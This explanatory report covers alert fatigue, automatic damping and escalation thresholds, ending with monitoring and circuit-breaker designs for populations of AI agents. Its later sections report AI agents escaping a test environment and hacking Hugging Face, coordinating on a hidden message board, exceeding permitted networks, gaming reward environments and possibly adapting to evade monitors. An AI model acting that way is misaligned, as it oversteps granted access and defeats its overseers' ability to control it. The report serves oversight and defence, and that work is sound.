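Alert fatigue could explain that judgement. Two outside experts who had used FireEye's product told Reuters that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, but they were guessing, and about generic alerts rather than those with the highest severity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) mentions frequent false alarms only as a possibility. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* reports that Target spoke of "a vast number of technical events" each week, but most logged events never become alerts.

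Even if the experts' guess is right, Target could probably have checked at least the most severe alerts. If it received 300 alerts a day and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 50 hours a day, enough for six or seven full-time analysts. Target had more than 300 information security staff, although they had other duties and some alerts would take much longer than ten minutes.

Other problems may have contributed:

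- **Wording:** the alert used the generic name "malware.binary", although details such as the addresses of the thieves' servers soon followed.
- **Ownership:** the warning had to pass between two teams on different continents, and the manager of the Minneapolis centre had left in October without a replacement.
- **Trust in a new tool:** Target was still introducing the detector, and two people familiar with its security operations said that staff might have been sceptical of it.
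- **A silenced response:** Target's team had turned off the option to delete malware automatically. The experts said that most customers did the same, because the software sometimes blocked legitimate email and web traffic.

Turning off automatic deletion may have been reasonable, but it meant that protection depended on a prompt response from people.

The Senate staff relied on published accounts, including Bloomberg Businessweek's, which relied heavily on unnamed sources. The agreement between the staff's report and those accounts is therefore not independent confirmation.

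Another retailer, Neiman Marcus, had a similar failure with far more alarms. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), intruders set off almost 60,000, which staff dismissed as false positives. A long attack can produce so many correct alarms that they seem to come from a faulty rule.

### The reports that Meta's developers left too long

Meta's FBDetect system provides the best evidence that warnings can go unheeded even without many false alarms. Developers acted late on its reports of two of FrontFaaS's four performance incidents in 2023 and took no action on about 11% of one month's reports.

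Yet reports are so rare that, by Yoon and colleagues' estimate, the average developer receives a false one only about once every 13 years. That is too seldom to cause alert fatigue, unless most reports go to a small group. The rarity could itself be a problem, because someone who sees a report every few years may not know how urgent it is or how to investigate it. Developers may also have been busy with alerts from other systems. Yoon and colleagues don't explain why the developers were late, so these are only possibilities.

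FBDetect reported two of the incidents, and developers responded late to both. But the incident record mostly contains failures, because a regression that a developer fixes promptly never becomes an incident. We therefore can't conclude from these two cases that developers ignore every serious report.

The warnings at Knight and Target are both hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because investigators study the warnings that came before a disaster but rarely the similar ones that no disaster followed. If one in 1,000 warnings of some kind precedes a disaster, a team that dismisses them all is right 99.9% of the time but still looks careless after the disaster.

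Whether the team was careless depends on how long it would have taken to check the warnings and what loss that could have prevented. Checking 1,000 warnings at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. That time would be well spent if it prevented a loss like Knight Capital's, but not if it only prevented a slow web page.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report describes three earlier warnings and the alert that led the company to stop the test.

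| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
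| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

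People investigated the alerts in June and July and found real activity both times, so alert fatigue explains little of what went wrong. The problem was that their findings didn't reach everyone who needed them. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of the response on 5 and 6 July did not. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that when it resumed testing, it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment.

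The warnings may have looked normal because the test measured hacking ability. A network scan would be alarming in most settings, but during such a test it can look like a sign that the test is working. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons for not acting.

Each warning that passes without harm can make the next one easier to accept, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. But a few harmless outcomes are poor evidence of safety. If each warning had a 5% chance of leading to serious harm, ten in a row would pass harmlessly about 60% of the time. After ten harmless warnings, the risk from each could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

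Ownership was also unclear. OpenAI notes that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. On 5 July, responders repaired a compromised service, which is standard security work, but someone also needed to ask why agents that were supposed to work separately were cooperating, and what they might do next. OpenAI's planned changes include rules on what to escalate and who can stop a test, so it evidently sees coordination among responders as part of the problem.

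OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response, a statement also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. But the public investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that OpenAI chose those dates. The account of the May and June warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

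OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The company expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so detecting the next unfamiliar behaviour may be harder. An earlier page also might not have prevented the intrusion. On-call staff received the 27 June alert two weeks beforehand and let the test continue.

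### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic, an AI company, trains its models on tasks in "training environments". Automated monitors flag environments with flaws, such as a way to earn a reward by cheating, and a person decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

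Overload is a plausible reason the warnings were not acted on. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, it froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use. But Anthropic doesn't report how many flags each reviewer handled or how many were wrong.

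Even fresh, careful reviewers would wrongly dismiss some correct flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If they judge 90% of each kind correctly, they dismiss nine of the correct flags. More than nine such dismissals would suggest fatigue only if the reviewers had been more accurate when they had fewer flags to check.

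Flags can also be difficult to judge. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating. Clearer criteria would help, and Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. But if reviewers need more evidence for each dismissal, each flag will take longer, and they had already fallen behind. Anthropic also expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise, which would reduce the reviewers' workload.

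An Anthropic experiment suggests how much wrongly dismissing a warning might matter. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The experiment concentrated many flawed environments in one training run, so it doesn't measure the harm from leaving a few in a normal run.

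## Automatic action or a call to a person

Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its technicians looked for the fault and the system kept trading. A rule that automatically disconnected the system from the market could have cut the loss. But automatic responses are sometimes wrong too, and malware detectors like Target's have blocked legitimate email.

Damping slows or stops activity automatically, without waiting for a person. It makes sense when the harm that builds up while a person responds outweighs the harm from stopping healthy activity by mistake.

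### Comparing the expected costs

Let p be the alarm's precision, H the extra harm if a real fault continues until a person stops it, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping automatically is cheaper on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C/(C + H).

If H is $10,000 and C is $500, automatic stops are worthwhile when at least 4.8% of alarms are real. If a needless stop costs $5,000 instead, at least 33% must be real. At Knight, a 20-minute delay cost roughly $200 million, so a 0.5% chance of a real fault would have justified disconnecting even if a needless disconnection had cost $1 million.

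This formula assumes that the person always makes the right decision in the end. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a fuller comparison that includes the misses and false alarms of both the person and the automation. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real and the automatic rule stops activity at every alarm. A person judges 90% of alarms correctly but takes 20 minutes, which costs $10,000 per real fault. Each fault that the person wrongly dismisses costs $50,000. The totals for 100 alarms are:

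| Cost of a needless stop | Automatic stop | Wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $40,000 | $284,000 |
| $5,000 | $400,000 | $320,000 |

Acting automatically and calling a person cost the same when a needless stop costs about $3,900. If the person never made mistakes, the break-even point would be $2,500.

A needless stop does much less harm if someone can undo it. Moving a suspicious email to a holding folder delays it, but deleting it may lose it for good. Each action therefore has its own break-even precision. A team could let software halve the rate of an activity on weak evidence, but page an engineer to decide whether to shut the activity down.

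### How much time a person has

Suppose a queue can grow 100-fold before it is full, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings. Suppose also that a person needs 20 minutes to answer a page, diagnose the problem and act.

| Doubling time | Time until the queue is full | Growth in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 1,024-fold |
| 5 minutes | 33 minutes | 16-fold |
| 30 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes | 1.6-fold |

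The person is too late if the queue doubles in less than about three minutes, and any detection delay leaves even less time. Doubling the queue's capacity adds only one more doubling time, which is two minutes in the fastest case.

A 20-minute response is optimistic for an unfamiliar fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in Amazon's cloud that began in a database many other services depend on. Engineers started investigating immediately but took about 50 minutes to find the source. With a 50-minute response, the queue would fill before anyone acted if the doubling time were below about seven and a half minutes.

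Damping can slow the growth enough for a person to respond, even if it doesn't solve the problem. For example, a limit of 1,000 net additions a minute turns a queue's exponential growth into a steady rise. A queue that holds 1,000 tasks and has a capacity of 100,000 then takes at least 99 minutes to fill.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives similar advice for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge argues that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

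### Forms of damping and their parts

| Form | What it does | Effect of a needless use | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps how much each user or program can do in a given time | Slows legitimate heavy users | Raise the limit |
| Load shedding | Rejects some requests when total demand nears capacity | Some requests fail | Accept requests again |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of code or settings | Delays a good release | Release it again, unless the data has changed in the meantime |
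| Quarantine | Isolates one component, account or file | Loses what it was contributing | Reconnect it |
| Full stop | Halts the whole activity | Causes an outage | Restart, which may be slow and bring a surge of delayed work |

Whichever form they choose, engineers have to specify:

- the trigger, or the measurement and level that start the damping;
- the scope, or what it affects;
- the release condition, which ends it;
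- separate thresholds for starting and stopping, so that it doesn't flap;
- a cap on how much the automation may remove.

Mendiratta and Fedorka, in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, give an example of staggered triggers. A service adds servers when processor use passes 50%, starts rejecting non-critical requests at 60% and starts rejecting critical ones at 80%. If it started rejecting requests at 45%, processor use could stay below 50%, and the service would never add the servers it needed.

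A single threshold for starting and stopping can cause flapping. If load shedding started and stopped at exactly 60%, rejecting requests might bring processor use down to 59%, which would let the requests back in and push use above 60% again. Stopping at 55% would leave a margin. Google's *Managing Load* describes a similar precaution in most autoscaling software, which adds servers quickly but waits longer before removing them because having too few does more harm.

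Google also recommends a limit on how large such software can make a service, and a kill switch that on-call engineers know how to use. Otherwise, a new release might have a bug that uses processor time without doing any work. The software would keep adding servers, and the bug would keep them busy, until the service had used its whole allowance.

Load shedding has limits because rejecting a request also takes work. In one of Mendiratta and Fedorka's examples, a group of servers can handle 130 requests a second and reject another 120 before the number of successful requests starts to fall. Traffic that doubles every two minutes would grow from 130 to 250 requests a second in less than two minutes, so runaway activity also needs a limit at its source.

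Google's engineers applied such a limit by hand after the launch of the game Pokémon GO in 2016. Players' phones retried failed requests simultaneously, which produced traffic spikes of up to 20 times the previous peak. The engineers moved the game's traffic to separate load balancers to protect other customers, then limited how much those load balancers would accept. This reduced the load enough for Niantic, the game's developer, to restore normal service and add capacity.

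### How route-flap damping cut off healthy networks

Internet routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach and by what path. A route flaps when it repeatedly disappears and returns, and each change makes other routers recalculate their paths. In the early 1990s, this work sometimes crashed routers. Route-flap damping, developed in 1993, makes a router temporarily ignore unstable routes.

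*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) describes how damping works. A router keeps a penalty score for each route it learns from each neighbour. Under Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and a change of path adds 500. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the penalty exceeds 2,000 and uses it again once the penalty falls below 750 or an hour has passed.

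For example, three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the penalty to about 2,743. It takes

15 × log₂(2,743/750) ≈ 28 minutes

to fall to 750. That may be reasonable for a route that keeps failing, but the same rule can suppress a route that failed only once.

When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours try other paths through one another until none is left, announcing each new path as they switch to it. In Mao and colleagues' example with five connected networks, an outside router receives three changes of path and then a withdrawal. Together these add 2,500 points, which decay reduces slightly. If the original route then comes back, the outside router ignores it for about 25 minutes. In simulations of larger groups, a single withdrawal and return could cut off the destination for up to an hour. Without damping, the route recovered in less than 30 seconds.

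The damping trigger counted messages, but one failure could generate many of them. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, cite a measured case in which a single withdrawal appeared as 41 events a few networks away. Mao and colleagues had proposed a trigger that ignored the typical pattern of path changes after a failure, but manufacturers hadn't adopted it. Routers had also become powerful enough to handle most flapping. Smith and Panigl therefore called the cure "worse than the disease" and recommended against using damping at all.

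Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, found a less drastic solution, a much higher threshold that could target the worst routes. In a week of measurements, only 3% of routes caused 36% of the messages at one router.

| Suppression threshold | Routes damped | Share of all routes | Reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
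| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold to 6,000 spares 90% of the routes that the old setting damped, but loses more than half of the reduction in messages. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates which routes it would suppress without suppressing any, so that an operator can measure the false alarms before they do harm.

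However, they advised manufacturers to leave the default settings unchanged to avoid disrupting existing networks, which may help explain why the old settings survived. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, found that at least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, mostly with outdated defaults.

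Better thresholds don't fix every problem with route flap damping. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping works as intended only when a route flaps persistently. Routers release a suppressed route at different times, and each release can trigger new messages that affect damping elsewhere. Routers that each damp correctly can therefore prolong a disturbance together. An attacker can also create false flaps to make routers suppress a victim's route.

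### Safety shutdown systems

Chemical plants and power stations instead use safety instrumented systems for their most dangerous failures. These systems respond whether or not an operator notices the alarm. Each has sensors to detect a specific hazard, a logic unit to determine whether to act, and equipment such as a valve to make the process safe. If a vessel gets too hot, for example, the system closes the valve that supplies heating fluid.

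The shutdown system is independent of the ordinary control system. If both used the same temperature sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the control system would keep heating the vessel and the shutdown system would do nothing. Operator alarms usually have lower thresholds than the automatic shutdown, which gives people a chance to correct the problem first.

Engineers choose each trigger by studying a particular hazard and how quickly the system must act to prevent an accident. They also use these studies to determine how reliable the shutdown must be.

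A shutdown system may sit idle for years, so a broken one can go unnoticed. If a component fails about once every 50 years on average and engineers test it annually, it will be broken about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, that rises to about 5%.

Online services can copy the independence and the testing, but they often lack an equally clear safe state. Closing a valve can make a vessel safe, but stopping a payment service prevents everyone from paying. For many services, a partial restriction is therefore a better first response than a full shutdown.

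### An outage that automation worsened and one it contained

The AWS outage began when two automated programs that maintained the database's internet address records interfered with each other. They deleted the addresses and left the records in a state that only people could repair. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the backlog of work then overwhelmed the system that manages new servers, and they did not get that system working again until 5:28.

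Health checks then made the problem worse. AWS's load balancers regularly test servers and stop sending traffic to those that fail. New servers were entering service before their network settings were ready, so healthy equipment kept failing one check and passing the next. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests, which triggered automatic failover and removed more capacity.

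Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, but engineers didn't turn off the failover until 9:36. The healthy capacity then returned and the connection errors stopped. An action that is usually easy to undo may be hard to reverse during an outage. Earlier, health-check failures had caused software to shut down servers that ran Lambda, another AWS service, when AWS couldn't reliably launch replacements.

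AWS responded by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. The right limit depends on spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, removing two raises the load on the rest to 87.5%. Removing four raises it to 117%, and the remaining servers start to fail too. When most servers fail a check at once, the check may be wrong, or removing them may do more harm than good. Slides from a 2023 USENIX conference describe an outage in which health checks sent a flood of traffic to the few servers that had recovered. Engineers broke the cycle by making the checks "ignore reality", which spread the traffic across all the machines.

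Automatic load shedding appears to have prevented a second outage at Netflix. Netflix's apps fetch some data in advance for programmes a viewer might watch. During an earlier outage, Android devices stored up failed requests for this data, and when service returned they sent 12 times the usual number. Netflix (2024) reports that the success rate for these requests fell as low as 20%, while more than 99.4% of requests from viewers who had pressed play succeeded.

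Nobody can know whether the surge would otherwise have caused an outage. But rejecting these requests as a precaution did little harm, because a viewer whose advance request fails only waits slightly longer after pressing play. The health checks at AWS, by contrast, removed capacity that customers needed.

### What automation does to operators

Reliable automation leaves people with fewer faults to practise on. Suppose a service has 50 faults a year and automation handles 99% of them. Its engineers then face one every two years, so if six of them share the work, each handles one about every 12 years. Those faults are also likely to be unusual, because the automation couldn't handle them.

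Bainbridge warned in 1983 that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that in manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An engineer woken by a page has no such preparation, which is another reason to doubt the 20-minute estimate.

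Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. This matters less for on-call engineers, because software monitors the telemetry for them, but they may still fail to notice that the software has stopped working properly.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Load shedding might reject 1% of background requests in January and 40% in June while viewers see no errors. By the time viewers are affected, the service has few background requests left to reject. A team can keep the fault visible by recording how often the automation acts and how much it removes, and by opening a ticket when either figure rises.

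Bainbridge recommends that operators regularly take manual control or practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should learn general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most operator training. For an on-call team, that training should include running the service with damping turned off.

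## Thresholds and escalation for populations of AI agents

An agent population is a group of AI agents, possibly with different owners, that act on one another or on shared resources. When many agents share work, their activity can grow faster than an on-call engineer can respond, so some of the damping has to be automatic. The thresholds for this damping are hard to choose because few operators have a long record of how agent populations normally behave.

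### What operators can measure

Most of the useful signals are ordinary rates and levels.

| Signal | What a sudden rise could mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Replies are prompting more replies | A large job needs coordination |
| Tool calls (requests to other software) | Agents are repeating a step that keeps failing | Users have brought a new kind of task |
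| Spending | Agents are using paid services without limit | A supplier has raised its prices |
| Newly started agents | Agents are delegating to ever more agents | A scheduled batch has begun |
| Use of a shared resource | One group is crowding out the rest | Many users have the same deadline |
| Correlated actions | Agents share a fault or are copying one another | Agents are responding to a real event |

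An operator can set a spending threshold without any history, as with a burn-rate alert. If a team budgets $30,000 a month and wants to know when agents use 2% of it in an hour, the threshold is $600 an hour.

Counts such as message and tool-call rates don't show whether the agents' work makes sense. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a public experiment called AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Both rates could have looked normal throughout.

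### How agents differ from ordinary services

Baselines for AI agents have to be built from short histories. If a company changes its agents' underlying model every two months, it sees only eight or nine Mondays with each version, too few to set a separate baseline for each hour of the week. A new model may also split tasks more finely or make more tool calls, which a detector trained on the old model would flag as a fault.

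Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents can also act in the same way at the same time without communicating. If thousands of shopping agents respond to one seller's price cut, the surge in demand may push that seller's price up and send them all to the next seller.

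Agents with different owners are harder to monitor and stop. Within one company, a single operator can read every log and stop every agent. If several companies share a platform, each sees only its own agents unless they agree to pool data. On the open internet, even counting participants is difficult. Security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

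Unlike a server, an agent might change its behaviour because someone is measuring it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to adapt to any fixed threshold. They recommend changing the measures over time and keeping the exact triggers secret. Reid and colleagues also advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of the rewards used to train agents, since training against a monitor could teach agents to evade it.

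If the limits are secret, an agent's owner can't design it to stay within them. One compromise is to publish hard caps, such as a maximum number of tool calls, and keep only the anomaly thresholds secret.

### Circuit breakers, delays and freezes

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels, which would slow or halt agents' activity when a measurement crosses a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger rate limits or higher fees for the agents responsible. A more serious anomaly could pause all non-essential activity. Each halt would alert people automatically, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

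Reid and colleagues also recommend tiered circuit breakers and a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. A delay slows the growth of activity even if no monitor detects a problem. Suppose activity doubles with each round of decisions and a round takes five minutes. In the 20 minutes a person might need to respond, activity grows 16-fold. Adding a five-minute delay makes each round last ten minutes, so activity grows only fourfold in that time. But the delay also slows every legitimate transaction, while a circuit breaker affects legitimate transactions only when it trips.

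Reid and colleagues would also match the agents' speed to the capacity of the people who check their work. If 200 agents each request one approval an hour and each approval takes two minutes, the requests create 6.7 hours of review work every hour. They would have a company with only two reviewers slow the agents, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

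*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes software that would compare each agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, using two independent scoring methods, and freeze the individual task if it found an anomaly. People would set the freeze thresholds, and agents could not change them. Every agent would also inherit a human owner from whoever created it, so a chain of delegated work would always lead back to a person.

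A panel of at least five people would decide what to do about a freeze. This protects against one person's careless or dishonest decision, but the panel would be slow to convene at night, so it suits tasks that can safely stay frozen until it meets.

### What monitoring cannot prevent

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve System, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that all such measures have a limit. They treat a model that many agents share as a common exposure, like a loan that every bank in a country has made. Adding more agents does not spread that risk.

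For example, suppose each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about two agents fail per day, and 20 failures on one day would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a flaw in the shared model that affects every agent at once. All the agents then fail together about once every 200 days, whether there are 200 of them or 2,000.

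Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, under their assumptions, no monitoring policy changes the eventual probability of an irreversible disaster. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, the chance over a year is about 31%, however quickly the monitor responds. Halving the daily chance, for instance by removing a dangerous permission, reduces the yearly chance to about 17%.

The proof assumes that monitoring can't intercept the irreversible action. That is true of an alarm that sounds after a payment has gone out, but not of a check that reliably blocks the payment first. Irreversible actions should therefore have preventive checks, and rate-based alarms should be used for harm that builds up gradually.

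### Few of the numbers have been tested

Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing limits for individual agents is "non-trivial". Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and say that calibrating them to real systems is an open problem. Ruan and Zhang planned simulations with up to 1,000 agents but had completed only small pilots with five when they published their design, so their claims about it are hypotheses.

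*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents waste resources, comes closer to a tested setting. It capped each task at 100 calls to the language model, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. The researchers chose the total token budget (tokens are the units of text a model processes) using separate validation data, then fixed it before the final test. This is sound because a budget tuned on the test data would look better than it really was.

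Even a well-chosen cap on each task's tool calls doesn't limit the population's total. If 200 tasks run at once, they can make 80,000 tool calls without any of them exceeding its cap of 400. If each task can start others, the total has no limit.

### Monitoring practice in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking tests in which agents had internet access to download tools. In 19 cases, agents went beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model accounted for two of the cases, the test began on 25 July and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

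Containment was fast, but OpenAI doesn't say when the first unauthorised action took place, so detection could have taken up to three days. An ordinary signal, the volume of network traffic, revealed the activity.

A single action can do harm without changing any aggregate measurement. For example, an agent might submit a false tip to a police website. One extra web form would not move a CUSUM on total activity, so catching it requires checking the action itself.

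Anthropic introduced a check of this kind after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

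Sampling is weak protection against rare events, and it detects them only after the harm has occurred. If reviewers check 5% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of missing a single bad run, and there must be 14 bad runs before they are more likely than not to see one.

Ending a test by mistake does little harm, so the classifier can reasonably act on weak evidence. Alerts to staff are a bigger constraint. With 100,000 test runs a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would receive 100 false alerts a day. Anthropic hasn't published the classifier's error rates, so it isn't clear how many alerts its staff handle.

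Anthropic now asks outside testers to adopt similar monitoring. It wants them to specify for the monitor exactly what each test permits, because the same network scan can be legitimate in one test and alarming in another. A run that exceeds its permitted scope should end automatically and trigger an alert to a person.

### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

People are often less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among AI agents by comparing single agents with teams in which a manager and eight programmers all used the same model.

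One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, three points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A single agent's good result on a task is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on it, and so is a team's good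 result on a different task.

The researchers used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after accounting for those three behaviours.

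| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Most of the benefit of having a lead came from more testing and from noticing and fixing more problems. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, and it also improved the worst runs. The group chat's average improvement could have been due to chance.

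Several plausible remedies failed to close the gap reliably on the sepsis task, including having agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The last result matters for escalation rules because a duty to report problems does little if nobody runs the whole system and sees them.

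The evidence is limited because the study used only Anthropic's models and deliberately made safety and cost conflict. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The safety leads were AI agents, so the experiment supports giving one agent clear authority within a team but doesn't test whether naming a human owner has the same effect.

### A worked design for a shared task queue

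Suppose four teams in one company run 200 agents that take tasks from a shared queue and can add tasks for one another. People and agents normally add a total of 100 tasks a minute, with a standard deviation of 20 after adjusting for the daily cycle. The agents can complete 150 tasks a minute, and the queue can hold 10,000.

The main signal is the number of new tasks requested each minute. This count includes requests that damping has held back, because otherwise damping would hide the fault that triggered it. Each task's record also includes its human owner and the task that created it, so the software can trace a "family" of tasks back to one original request.

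These records show how many further tasks each task creates on average. Normally the average is 0.5, so the 50 tasks a minute that people submit lead to 50 / (1 − 0.5) = 100 in total. If the average rises to two-thirds, the total reaches 150 a minute, which is all the agents can handle. If it reaches 1, the total never stops growing. Ten minutes of normal activity provides about 1,000 tasks, which is easily enough to distinguish 0.5 from two-thirds if most of those tasks have finished creating others.

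**CUSUM settings.** The company tunes its CUSUM for a large rise of 2σ, or 40 tasks a minute. The allowance k is half of that, so each minute's requests count towards the running total S only after the software subtracts 120. By Siegmund's formula, two alarm levels give these results:

| Alarm level | Action | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 2σ rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 tasks | Local damping | 1 day | 3.5 minutes |
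| 90 tasks | Page | 30 days | 5.2 minutes |

Damping can tolerate more false alarms because it is easy to undo. One false page a day would average 0.5 per 12-hour shift, slightly above the average of 0.43 incidents per shift at which only 1% of shifts exceed Google's limit.

The company has to measure the total's standard deviation directly. The standard deviation would be 10 instead of 20 if the agents acted independently and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, but an average correlation of 0.015 between pairs of agents is enough to double it. If the company assumed independence and used 10, the chart would raise a false page about every 53 minutes instead of every 30 days.

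A model upgrade could cause similar problems. If the new model harmlessly raises requests from 100 to 120 a minute, S no longer tends to fall, and false pages arrive about every half hour. The company therefore gives a new model a small share of the tasks first and compares it with the old one over the same period. Until the company has a new baseline, it relies on limits based on capacity and spending.

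**Local damping.** When S reaches 56, the queue holds new tasks on a separate list if their family has added more than ten in the past minute. Because the tasks are held rather than rejected, agents have no reason to retry, and the owner can release them if the work is legitimate. Held tasks can't create others, which slows the growth.

The on-call engineer receives a page when S reaches 90 or when damping has lasted 30 minutes. The second condition covers a fault that damping has contained but not fixed. After a false alarm, damping usually ends in about 15 minutes, so this condition should add few false pages. The page lists the fastest-growing family, its original request and its owner. If nobody acknowledges the page within five minutes, it goes to a second person.

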